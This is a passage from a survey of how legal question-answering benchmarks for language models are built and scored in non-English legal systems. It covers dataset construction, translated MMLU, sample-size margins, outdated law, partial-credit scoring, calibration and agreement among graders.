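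Some of the low scores result mainly from answer formatting rather than mistakes about the law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.055 without examples because it added an explanation to the required 1 or 0, and the scoring rule treated every such reply as "false". With four examples to follow, it scored 0.751.

A JBE-QA score can't be compared with the examination's pass mark either. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on whole questions from the 2024 paper. GPT-4.1 answered about 40 percent of them correctly and earned 67 of 175 points, below the pass mark of 93. The same model scored 0.724 on JBE-QA, which presents each statement separately.

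The paper attributes such gaps to the difficulty of weighing several statements together, but arithmetic could account for much of this one. A model that judges 73 percent of statements correctly would get every part of a three-part question right only about 39 percent of the time (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73). GPT-4.1 averaged 94.7 points, just above the pass mark, after training on whole questions from earlier years and with a second pass to check its answers.

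The examination part of *TUSI* has about 500 questions from three years of Iranian bar examinations, kept in their original four-option format. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, got 33.0 percent right without a search tool, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 57.5 percent. The dataset lists the law behind each question but not the article, so if one article of the civil code were amended, finding the affected questions would mean rereading every question on that code.

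Another risk with published examinations is that a model may answer correctly by reproducing a memorized answer key rather than by applying the law. This risk also affects Morocco's MizanQA and Ukraine's UA-JudgeExam.

### Questions from the public

Unlike clients, examiners usually state the relevant facts and leave out the rest. The other part of *TUSI* starts from about 608,000 questions that people in Iran asked lawyers online. The team kept only those whose answers cited at least one of a chosen set of laws. They then used Gemma 3 27B to discard questions where the cited articles didn't support the answer or the answer didn't fit the question. A legal expert checked random samples of the remaining questions, and the team adjusted the filter until the expert was satisfied. This left 1,999 questions, each with one to three governing articles.

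*VLQA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a Vietnamese dataset, draws on a similar source, but people checked every question in it. The team collected about 430,000 questions from legal advice websites, then dropped those that cited repealed articles, whole documents instead of articles, or articles outside their collection of 59,636. Two law students independently checked each remaining item, and an experienced legal expert reviewed the results. The final dataset has 3,129 questions.

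The expert's review changed the answer, the cited articles or both in about 26 percent of the items, and the answer itself in 11 percent. Those items had already passed the automatic filters, so it is risky to check only random samples, as *TUSI* did, instead of reading every item.

Both projects also changed the mix of questions by filtering them. The filters would remove an answer such as "it depends on your contract" because it cites no article, even though it may be good advice. Ninety-four percent of VLQA's questions rely on at most two articles. A high score on either dataset is weak evidence that a model can handle the less tidy questions the filters removed.

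The way clients word their questions makes the governing article hard to find. Keyword search, which did best on the Nepali court decisions, found only 52 percent of the relevant articles within its first five results on VLQA. BGE-m3, a program that compares texts by meaning, found 69 percent. On *TUSI*'s questions, the best search method found 41 percent.

The published answer scores come from small or older models, so they don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. For *TUSI*, a language model rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. Gemma 3 27B averaged 1.95 without search and 2.42 with a search tool that also follows links between articles, while GPT-5-nano averaged 2.11 without search. For VLQA, models answered 100 questions with retrieved articles in the prompt, and legal professionals read the answers. They found 13 errors in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 52 in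 Qwen2.5-14B's, though 40 of the 52 were errors of format or language.

### Questions that lawyers write

A separate Vietnamese team had lawyers write the questions for *VLegal-Bench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The team built a search tool for 55,000 legal documents then in force, and senior lawyers chose the topics and sources. Two junior lawyers divided up the items for each task. After every 100 items, they answered each other's questions without seeing the original answers.

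This blind swap shows whether a question has one defensible answer. The two lawyers gave the same answer on 92.39 percent of VLegal-Bench's 10,450 items. They settled 683 of the 794 disagreements by discussion and left the other 111 to a senior lawyer. VLQA's students instead saw the existing answer and judged whether it was right, which makes it easier to agree with a mistake.

The work took about 1,400 hours, or only eight minutes per item, and cost about $8,400 at roughly $6 an hour, before the supervisors' extra pay. It went quickly partly because the lawyers didn't write every item from scratch. For a task on amendments and repeals, they reviewed questions that the team had generated from a database of links between legal documents.

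VLegal-Bench has 22 tasks, many of which, such as marking names in a text, are not legal QA. On questions about what a given article provides or which article covers a point, the Vietnamese legal model CMC-AI-Legal-32B scored highest, with 87.91 percent to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 84.19. Choosing the article that applies to a short legal question was much harder. CMC-AI-Legal-32B also led that task, with 41.67 percent to GPT-4o's 38.83. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no published score on it.

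Scores can mislead when most items have the same answer, as in the task of spotting conflicts between provisions. CMC-AI-Legal-32B scored 86.41 out of 100 at identifying conflicts, which Nguyen and colleagues present as a success for specialised training. But Llama-2-13B, one of the weakest models in the study, scored 85.91 and got zero on the cases without a conflict, as a model would by answering "conflict" every time. These scores imply that about three quarters of the 161 items contain a conflict. JBE-QA is less open to this problem because 52.4 percent of its statements are false and the rest are true.

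The paper also calls VLegal-Bench the first benchmark for a civil-law system. China's LAiW, from 2023, is older.

### Questions that a model generates

A language model can write questions about any provision, even one that no examination has covered yet. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 697 questions and answers about amended provisions of German law for *Asking For An Old Friend*. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted only 312 of them, or 45 percent.

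Some questions were rejected because their answers contained legal errors. Others combined several problems, concerned an amendment that had changed only the wording, or had the same answer under the old and new law. A reader without legal training would probably have missed most of these faults. The generated questions on Saudi law in ArabLegalEval need the same kind of checking.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues used models more narrowly to build *NitiBench+*. Claude Opus 5 selected court decisions that applied at least three provisions, and Claude Fable 5 turned each into a set of facts and questions. The reference answers are copied word for word from the judgment, so a model can't invent the law in them, though it can still write a poor question. Human annotators compared every item with the original ruling. A Claude model also leads the benchmark's ranking, so it would help to repeat the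 selection and extraction with another company's model to check for bias.

### How many questions are enough

A score is an estimate from a sample of all the questions that the team could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95 percent margin of error, in either direction, is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 80 percent on 79 questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 points (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 79) ≈ 0.088), so the model might plausibly score anywhere from 71 to 89 percent on a much larger set of similar questions. For a model that scores 42 percent on 1,776 questions, the margin is about 2 points.

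Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Near a score of 50 percent, where the margin is widest, it is about 10 points with 100 questions, 5 with 400 and 2.5 with 1,600. With 100 questions, the Norland team could therefore tell a good chatbot from a bad one but couldn't rank two good ones.

The margin of error is wider for any part of a benchmark than for the whole. The test set of *NitiBench+* has 500 items in 17 fields of law, with 29 or 30 in each. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, a score of 50 percent in one field would have a margin of error of 18 points.

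On *TUSI*'s 500 bar questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 36.8 percent with ordinary search and 37.7 percent with the search tool that follows links between articles. The difference is about five answers, too few to establish that one tool is better.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. JBE-QA's statements come in groups, each from one exam question, and a model that is weak on a topic may get the whole group wrong. Its 3,464 statements therefore carry less information than 3,464 unrelated ones would. The formula also doesn't account for errors in the answer key. If VLQA had kept the wrong answers that its reviewer corrected, collecting more questions of the same quality would have made the margin smaller without making the score more accurate.

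### When the law changes

One VLQA question asks about the base salary that Vietnam uses to calculate public pay and benefits. The original answer was 1,490,000 dong a month. A new decree raised the figure to 1,800,000 dong from July 2023, so the reviewer replaced both the answer and the legal article, and the answer will need updating again when another decree changes the figure.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how much of their earlier benchmark, NitiBench, had gone out of date. Its 3,729 questions on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code use the 2024 text. Two years later, 2.3 percent of its citations were outdated, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. Even that small a share could affect a ranking, since less than 0.3 points separate the top three models on the *LegalBench* leaderboard. An outdated answer key also penalises models that have learned the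 new rule.

The simplest remedy is to leave out any question whose law has changed. According to Prior and colleagues, GerLayQA, a German dataset of questions from an online forum, excludes them. But this can shrink a benchmark severely. For the tax part of the original NitiBench, the Thai team used only rulings from after 2021 that matched the latest Revenue Code, and ended up with 50 questions.

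Updating the answers lets a benchmark keep its old questions, but someone has to keep updating them as the law changes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that JBE-QA's answers are not updated automatically when Japanese law changes. Each item includes the year of its examination, but the prompt they describe omits it, so a model answering a question from 2015 isn't told to apply the law of 2015.

Adding dates solves both problems. The Norland team could keep two versions of its question, each with the wording of section 12 that applies to it.

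| Date in the question | Agreed answer | Governing text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice received 3 March 2024 | 30 days | Section 12, old version | Until 31 December 2024 |
| Notice received 3 March 2026 | 15 days | Section 12, current version | From 1 January 2025 |

If parliament changes the period again, the team adds an end date to the second row and creates a third row, so the old questions remain correct.

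A benchmark needs to record the version of each section as well as its number. *NitiBench+* gave 13 open-weight models the sections that the court had applied, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. With the current text, scores fell by 0.25 points out of 10 where the section had been amended and by 0.79 where it had been repealed. Where an amendment had changed the rule itself, scores fell by 0.45. A separate score for citing the right sections hardly changed for amended law, because an amended section usually keeps its number, so a benchmark that checks only section numbers would miss these errors.

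Two Chinese benchmarks also cover when laws were in force. *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether models can identify when a version of a statute took effect and which version was in force on a given day. For *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), law students labelled provisions of three Chinese statutes with the start and end dates of their validity, across 13 versions from 2000 to 2025.

In one of the German questions, a tenant receives notice in February 2025 and objects by email. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required a signed written objection. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough, so the tenant's objection is valid.

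Prior and colleagues put 115 questions of this kind to two models, chosen because their training data ended before the amendments. In a closed-book test, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24 percent. Neither gave fully correct reasoning for any question. Because of how the models were chosen, these results show the effect of outdated knowledge, not how well the models reason about law. With a search tool that returned only provisions in force on the date in the question, both models reached the right outcome in at least 83 percent of cases.

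VLegal-Bench tests knowledge of amendments and repeals more directly, with 800 questions about how legal documents relate to each other. No model scored above 28 percent, and the paper concludes that models have a fundamental weakness here. In the sample question, the model must pick, from four options, the decree that is the legal basis for a particular 2025 circular. If the other questions also have four options, guessing would score about 25 percent, and nearly all the models scored close to that. The top scorer, Llama-2-13B, was released two years before that circular. The task probably measures whether a model has memorised document numbers, which a lawyer would look up.

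Assigning dates to questions depends on access to old versions of the law. Germany has no official public database of past versions in machine-readable form, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website. If no such archive exists, a team can still record the cut-off date and save a copy of every article it cites. Only ten of the 53 benchmarks in the *NitiBench+* audit clearly give the date of their legal text.

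## Why translated questions fall short

Translating an English benchmark can produce a poor legal test. The translator may change the legal meaning, the other legal system may lack the concept, or a perfectly translated question may still be about another country's law. Translation does save a team most of the work of collecting questions, because the items and answer key already exist and a machine can produce an Arabic or Swahili version within hours.

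### Wrong meaning, missing concept, foreign law

A small translation error can reverse the correct answer. In Norland, the 15 days for contesting an eviction start when the tenant receives the notice. Suppose a notice is dated 1 March, arrives on 3 March, and the tenant objects on 17 March. The objection is in time because the period ends on 18 March. If the translator writes "15 days from the date of the notice", the period ends on 16 March and the objection is late, but the answer key still has it as in time, so a model that reads the translation correctly is marked wrong.

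*AssamLegalTrans* (Singh, Baruah and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in machine translations of Indian court judgments from English into Assamese. Sources of error included legal terms, names, abbreviations and sentences that have to change from passive to active. Changing the voice can alter the meaning, because "notice must be given" doesn't specify who must give it, and a translator who makes the sentence active will usually have to name someone.

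Some legal concepts have no exact counterpart in another country's legal system. South Korea, for example, licenses certified judicial scriveners. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) list paralegal, legal document assistant and notary public as the nearest American occupations, but note that none is a direct equivalent. A question about what a judicial scrivener may do for a client could have a different answer for each of these occupations.

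English law generally enforces a promise only if it is made in a deed or the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. German law does not require consideration. If a translator explains the term to German readers, the explanation gives away part of the rule that the question should test.

One question from MMLU, the general English test, would still test knowledge of American law even if it were translated flawlessly. It concerns the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings that American states have adopted. The question is when a seller implicitly guarantees that goods suit the buyer's particular purpose. The correct answer is that the seller must know the purpose and know that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) includes it among its examples of questions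 that need local knowledge.

Their benchmark contains all of MMLU in 42 languages, including some, such as Swahili, that have no known legal QA benchmark. The Swahili version of the sales question still tests American law. Kenya may have a similar rule, but a correct answer isn't evidence that the model can state Kenya's rule correctly.

A better translator can correct a mistranslation. If a legal concept has no local equivalent, the team can add an explanation or drop the question. But when the answer depends on foreign law, someone has to look up the local rule and write a new answer.

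### Contracts and privacy policies in Arabic

*ArabLegalEval* (Hijazi, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2024) combines new questions on Saudi law with four LegalBench tasks translated into Arabic. The team chose tasks that needed little adaptation to another country, and all four are about reading contracts, website terms or privacy policies.

To choose a translator, they ran four systems on 14,000 pairs of English and Arabic texts from United Nations documents. They scored the output with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version. For single-word overlap, the open-source system Opus MT scored 0.52, Microsoft's Azure 0.45, Google 0.41 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.33.

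That is weak evidence about legal translation. A correct translation that uses different words from the reference gets a low ROUGE score, and UN documents don't much resemble a website's terms of service. Opus MT may also have had an advantage, because it was trained on OPUS, a public collection of translations that includes UN documents.

The researchers then translated the consumer-contract task with three of the systems and asked legal experts to rate the translations of five examples, each consisting of a contract text and its question. Opus MT averaged 4.0 out of 5, Azure 3.6 and Google 3.3. The experts preferred Opus MT 60 percent of the time and Azure 40 percent.

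Five examples are too few to distinguish 4.0 from 3.6, and far too few to estimate how often translation changes an answer. If one item in ten had such an error, a random sample of five would contain no errors 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). An outside legal expert also reviewed the translated tasks, but Hijazi and colleagues don't report how many errors the expert found.

GPT-4 scored translations higher than the experts did. It gave every translation in its sample a 4 or a 5, while the experts' average for the best system was 4.

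One sample translation in the paper contains errors. In the English terms, users might post "a product or restaurant review", but in the Arabic they might post either a product or a review of a restaurant. The Arabic also leaves out a sentence directing users to a section on their rights in their own content. Neither error affects the accompanying question, which is whether Google will help if someone uses a person's content without permission. But the missing sentence would remove some of the evidence for answering a question about users' rights.

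Hijazi and colleagues tested six models, all from 2024 or earlier, with four kinds of prompt. The scores are F1, here as percentages.

| Translated task | What the model must do | Items in the dataset | Highest F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract questions | Answer a question about a contract clause | 88 | 99% (Command R Plus) | 1% |
| Consumer contracts | Answer yes or no about a website's terms of service | 400 | 90% (GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B) | 31% |
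| Privacy-policy questions | Decide whether a clause is relevant to a question | 10,931 | 74% (GPT-4) | 14% |
| Privacy-policy entailment | Decide whether a description of a clause is correct | 4,385 | 66% (Command R Plus) | 0% |

Each figure in the "highest" column is the best of 24 combinations of model and prompt, and scores varied widely with the prompt. GPT-4 scored 31 percent on consumer contracts with a short instruction and 90 percent when the prompt included one solved example. Command R Plus scored between 29 and 99 percent on contract questions, depending on the prompt. The contracts were the same each time, so the low scores reflect the prompts more than the models' ability to read a contract in Arabic.

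Even the 99 percent score has little to do with Saudi law, because the question includes the clause and the model only has to read it. A Saudi lawyer whose client had signed such a contract would also have to consider whether Saudi law enforces the clause, which none of the four tasks covers. By choosing tasks that needed little localisation, the researchers sensibly avoided testing American rules in Arabic, but they also left out Saudi rules.

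### Pakistan's constitution in Urdu

A translated question can be about local law. *LEGAL-UQA* (Faisal and Yousaf, 2024) is based on the constitution of Pakistan, which is available in both English and Urdu. GPT-4 generated one to three question-answer pairs from the English text of each of 312 articles, depending on the article's length. The researchers removed five faulty or duplicate pairs, leaving 619.

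A related model, GPT-4o, then translated them into Urdu. Its prompt included the official Urdu text of the article so that it could copy the constitution's own legal terms, which is a good safeguard against wrong terminology. However, people checked only 30 randomly chosen pairs. Even if all 30 were correct, as many as one in ten of the full set could still be wrong.

The researchers tested models on 124 of the questions, supplying the relevant article each time, and people marked the Urdu answers right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got 123 right (99.19 percent). Two Gemini 1.5 models got 122 and Mistral Large got 120. A much smaller model the researchers had trained on the other 495 questions got 92. The markers were fluent in Urdu but had limited legal expertise, so they could have accepted an answer that sounded right but misstated the law.

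The near-perfect score is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read an article of the constitution in Urdu and answer a simple question about it. That ability is useful in a country where, as Faisal and Yousaf note, most legal documents are in English and few litigants know enough English to follow a court case.

GPT-4 was instructed to base every answer on the text of one article, so the test showed the model the answer each time. The result is therefore not evidence that the model knew the constitution. The questions also never require combining two articles or applying one to a dispute whose outcome is unclear.

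Retrieval was much less reliable. The better of two search programs ranked the right article first for only 53 percent of the questions and included it in the first five results for 77 percent. A chatbot that relied on the top result would therefore use the wrong article for almost half of these questions. Faisal and Yousaf didn't run a closed-book test, which would show how much the models could make up for this from memory.

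### American law in translated MMLU

Most translated law questions come from general benchmarks. MMLU, for example, has 57 subjects, including professional law, and developers often report scores on its translations as a measure of multilingual ability.

For Global-MMLU, annotators reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, and marked 28 percent as needing knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that need regional knowledge, 84.9 percent concern North America or Europe, and 73.9 percent of the questions that need knowledge of Western culture are about the United States. Singh and colleagues name the law questions as one of the parts specific to the United States.

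In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) classify three translated versions of MMLU as covering a single country, though each version has 14 to 42 languages. A model's score on "professional law" in Arabic is thus mainly a score on American law, and a developer who reports it as legal ability in Arabic misleads readers.

Global-MMLU recommends reporting scores on culture-bound questions separately. It ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on the culture-bound questions, and on the rest. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culture-bound questions and 3.4 on the rest. Part of this difference comes from the sizes of the two sets. There are only 792 culture-bound questions, so chance moves the ranks more. The other 2,058 make up most of the whole sample, so their ranking tends to be closer to the overall one.

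*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger argument for native questions. It compares how 30 models ranked on several benchmarks with how users ranked them in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, which uses questions from Chinese examinations, 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU, and 0.49 for the human-translated Chinese version of Global-MMLU.

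Better translation therefore made almost no difference, as expected if the main problem is the questions' subject matter. A Chinese translation of ARC, a set of science questions, reached 0.82, higher than the native examinations. The answers to science questions don't change from one country to another. The comparison is limited because users vote on all kinds of conversations, seldom about law, and a sample of 30 models leaves a wide margin of error.

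Hong and colleagues tested models on questions from 14 Korean licensing examinations, four of them legal, and compared the scores with those on OpenAI's Korean translation of MMLU. The two sets of scores differed substantially, especially in law. Several leading models of mid-2025 met the pass criteria for most of the medical licences but did badly on the legal ones.

The paper's phrase for the law results, "nearly fail", is too strong for the best model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, passed 12 of the 14 examinations, so it must have passed at least two of the four legal ones. The Korean questions may also be harder than the translated ones, regardless of which country's law they test. Even so, for someone choosing a legal assistant in Seoul, a good score on the translated law questions is a poor guide to performance on the Korean examinations.

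Translated MMLU has ordinary translation errors as well. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) used three model judges to check machine translations into 20 European languages. Depending on the language, at least two judges agreed on an error of meaning in roughly 150 to 320 of every 1,000 MMLU items. They rated 82 percent of these errors as major. Longer items tended to have worse translations, so legal questions that begin with a paragraph of facts may be translated worse than shorter ones. The error rates are rough because people did not check the judges' verdicts on a large scale.

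### Losing the country in translation

The language of a legal question often suggests which country's law it is about. A question in Korean about the voting age probably refers to South Korea, but its English translation could refer to any country.

INCLUDE-2.0 provides evidence that this may matter. Its questions come from local sources in 91 languages, and GPT-5.5 translated each one into English. One category contains questions whose answers differ between regions, such as those on civil procedure or professional licensing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75.9 percent on these in the original languages and 67.7 percent in English. On questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those on mathematics, its score fell only from 77.0 to 76.0 percent. The scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 also fell more on the region-dependent questions.

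The missing clue is only one possible explanation. Models may also recall local rules more easily in the language they learned them in, or GPT-5.5 may have translated legal terms badly. Most of the open-weight models did better in English on both kinds of question, presumably because they handle the original languages less well. In any case, a team can easily supply the clue by naming the country in each question before translating it.

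### What translation is good for

The most obvious argument for translation is that it costs less. The MMLU test set that Thellmann and colleagues examined has 280,840 items across its 20 languages. At VLegal-Bench's pace of eight minutes per item, lawyers would need more than 37,000 hours to produce that many.

Translation saves less work in a country with public examinations. For most of the Korean licences, Hong and colleagues downloaded the official papers and had GPT-4o extract the text, which people then only had to correct. Translation also doesn't produce new questions. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that training a model on test questions in one language can raise its scores in another, so a model may already have learned some of the answers to a translated version of a well-known English test.

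The better argument for translation is that some comparisons need identical questions. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on American law in English and 60 percent on Norland law in Norland's language. The model may read the language badly, know less about Norland's law, or have faced harder questions. Asking the same questions in both languages removes the difference in law and most of the difference in difficulty.

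da Silva and Eicher built their comprehension test on this principle, varying only the language of the passage. The models always replied in English, so poor writing in another language couldn't lower their scores. Some doubt remains even then, because a translation can have more complicated sentences than the original or share more words with the question, and either can change how hard an item is.

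ArabLegalEval's four translated tasks could be used to compare models' scores in English and Arabic, since the English originals are public. The published results cover only the Arabic versions, so they don't show how much the change of language lowered the models' scores.

A team can get the same control without importing foreign law by translating questions from the local language into English, as Romanou and colleagues did. Norland's lawyers would write a question about section 12 in their own language and then have it translated into English, with Norland named in both versions. The original tests whether a model can answer a Norland tenant, and the English copy helps show whether a wrong answer comes from the language or the law. The official translations of EU legislation make a similar comparison possible.

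## Scoring the answers

### Questions with several correct options

Suppose a Norland exam lists five statements about eviction notices. Statements A, B and C are correct, but a model selects A, B and D. A tenant who relied on that answer would believe one false statement and miss a true one. The benchmark's builders have to decide how much credit to give the answer.

*MizanQA* (Bahaj and Ghogho, 2026) uses three kinds of score for Moroccan exam questions. Each question has 2 to 12 options, of which 1 to 10 are correct. Strict accuracy gives one point for an exact match and nothing otherwise, so the model above gets 0.

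The F1-like score gives partial credit. It combines precision, which falls with each wrong pick, and recall, the share of the correct options that the model found:

precision = correct picks / (correct picks + α × wrong picks)

recall = correct picks / all correct options

F1-like score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The penalty α is at least 1, and a higher value makes each wrong pick lower the score more. With α = 1, the model's precision and recall are both 2/3, so it scores 0.67. With α = 2, precision drops to 2/4 and the score to 0.57.

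The partial-match score subtracts a penalty β, between 0 and 1, for each wrong pick:

partial-match score = (correct picks − β × wrong picks) / all correct options

A negative result counts as 0. The model scores (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33, with β = 1 and (2 − 0.5) / 3, or 0.50, with β = 0.5. The overall score is the average over a benchmark's questions.

| Selection (A, B and C are correct) | Strict accuracy | F1-like, α = 1 | F1-like, α = 2 | Partial match, β = 1 | Partial match, β = 0.5 |
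|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A, B, D | 0 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All five | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Selecting all five options takes no legal knowledge, yet it scores higher than A, B and D under three of the four partial-credit methods. Setting β to 1 is the best protection against this, because selecting every option then earns nothing on any question where at least half the options are wrong.

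The choice of score can also greatly change a published result. The same answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash to the Moroccan questions received 42 percent under strict accuracy and 65 percent under the F1-like score with α = 1.

Under strict accuracy, the chance level is about 7 percent with four options, compared with 25 percent for a question with one correct answer. With five options, which allow 31 selections, it is 3.2 percent. If a model were told that three of the five options were correct, ten selections would remain and the chance level would rise to 10 percent.

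The score from guessing depends on the method used. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a test of malware analysis, has questions with nine options. Someone who first picks at random how many options to tick would get 0.63 percent of the questions right, while someone who always ticks one would get 4.3 percent, because about 39 percent of the questions have a single correct answer.

### Confidence and calibration error

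A wrong answer does less harm if it is marked as uncertain. Calibration error measures the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about Norland law:

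| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 points.

When a question has several correct options, Bahaj and Ghogho ask the model for its confidence in each option it selects. They calculate one calibration error for single options and another for whole selections. They calculate the confidence in a whole selection by multiplying the confidences in its options, so three options at 90, 90 and 80 percent give 65 percent. This assumes that the options are independent and ignores the possibility that the model missed a correct one.

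Confidence figures can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. The model in the table got 64 of its 100 answers right. If it had stated 64 percent confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but a tenant couldn't have used those figures to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this weakness.

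A more direct measure for a legal adviser is how often a model is wrong with high confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counts wrong legal conclusions given with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. These made up 31.7 percent of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT.

Models are also overconfident on general questions from many languages and cultures. In *MSQA* (2026), most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they stated more than 90 percent confidence. The paper calls GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but its calibration error was still 34 points.

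### How far lawyers agree on a written answer

Qualified lawyers can give the same written answer very different marks. India's Supreme Court holds an examination to qualify Advocates-on-Record, the only lawyers who may file cases there. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) had three models answer three papers from the 2023 examination, on procedure, professional ethics and leading cases.

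The researchers paired each model's script with that of the exam's top candidate and removed the names. Five Advocates-on-Record marked every pair without being told which script was which. The rubric covered legal accuracy, use of authorities, structure, depth and language.

| Script | Lowest total from a grader | Highest total from a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Top candidate | 214.5 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 194 | 215.5 |
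| DeepSeek R1 | 148 | 194 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 147 | 154 |

All five graders put the candidate ahead of Gemini, but the margin ranged from 9 marks to 50. One grader gave the candidate's procedure paper 69 marks and another gave it 98. A benchmark graded by a single lawyer could therefore show either a narrow gap or a wide one.

The comparison is demanding because the human script came from the best candidate. The blinding was also imperfect, because some model answers opened with phrases such as "As an aspiring Advocate on Record", and graders complained of an artificial tone. Their more substantial complaints were that the models left out controlling precedents, cited cases without explaining their relevance and padded their answers.

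Juvekar and colleagues left out the drafting paper after an examiner found Gemini's attempt "not evaluable" because it ignored the court's required format. But on multiple-choice papers, Gemini beat the average top score in all four examinations they tested. In the Delhi judicial service examination, it averaged 182.5 out of 200, against 162.7 for the top candidates. Multiple-choice scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model writes for a court. All three models date from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

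In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) traced graders' disagreement in a Thai experiment to a gap in the marking rules. They gave three examiners and 26 model judges the same 15 answers to grade, along with the official answers and the Bar Council's rubric. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among a panel of three leading models.

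Most of the difference came from three answers to a question about a company director's authority. Each reached the right conclusion but didn't cite section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which decides the point. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable and gave 1, 1 and 2 out of 10. The other two gave between 6 and 8. The rubric sets no deduction for such an omission. Without these three answers, agreement was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the models.

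None of the 26 models consistently marked as strictly as the first examiner, and 22 were close to the other two. The models' high agreement with each other therefore doesn't show that the lenient reading is right. The alpha figures are also very uncertain because they are based on only 15 answers. For the examiners, the 95 percent range runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

For *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong and colleagues use the same Bar Council scale and take the median of the judges' marks. The median limits the influence of one judge's unusual marks but can't correct a misreading that all the judges share. It would be better for the examiners to decide how many marks to deduct for a missing section and add that to the rubric.

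### Model judges and what they need

Model judges are popular because they are cheap. In *GreekBarBench*, Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) spent less than $60 to have GPT-4.1-mini do all the automatic marking for 13 models. Their benchmark has 310 questions from the Greek bar examinations of 2015 to 2024, in which candidates can consult the legal codes. Each model gets the relevant chapters of the codes, about 62,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, and has to find the right articles in them.

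In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with pure acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the model must say who is liable. A good answer cites article 914 of the Civil Code for the assistant's negligence and article 922 for the employer's liability. It must also identify the facts that support each conclusion.

The official examiners give one mark from 1 to 10 and have no explicit guidelines. Chlapanis and colleagues instead give separate marks from 1 to 10 for the facts, the cited articles and the analysis, then average them. Lawyers highlighted the parts of each reference answer that matter for each mark, including the few words that an answer must not miss. Highlighting takes less work than assigning points to every step.

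To test the judges, two Greek lawyers marked models' answers to 87 questions, with five models in each exam session. Agreement between the lawyers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74. Chlapanis and colleagues also used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently two graders' marks rank one model above another and has a maximum of 1. The lawyers scored 0.85 against each other. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.723 against the lawyers with a plain prompt and 0.856 with the highlighted passages.

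GPT-4.1-mini therefore ranked the models about as reliably as a second lawyer would, but this doesn't show that it marked each answer correctly. With the highlighting, Gemma 3 27B's agreement with the lawyers fell from 0.819 to 0.749, so a rubric that improves one judge can make another worse.

With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.40 and GPT-4.1 scored 8.32. Human candidates averaged 7.78, and the top 5 percent scored at least 8.87. Chlapanis and colleagues call the human figures illustrative because the official committee, not GPT-4.1-mini, marked the candidates. When the two lawyers marked answers to the 2024 papers, they scored every model they assessed below the average candidate, but they did not assess Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1.

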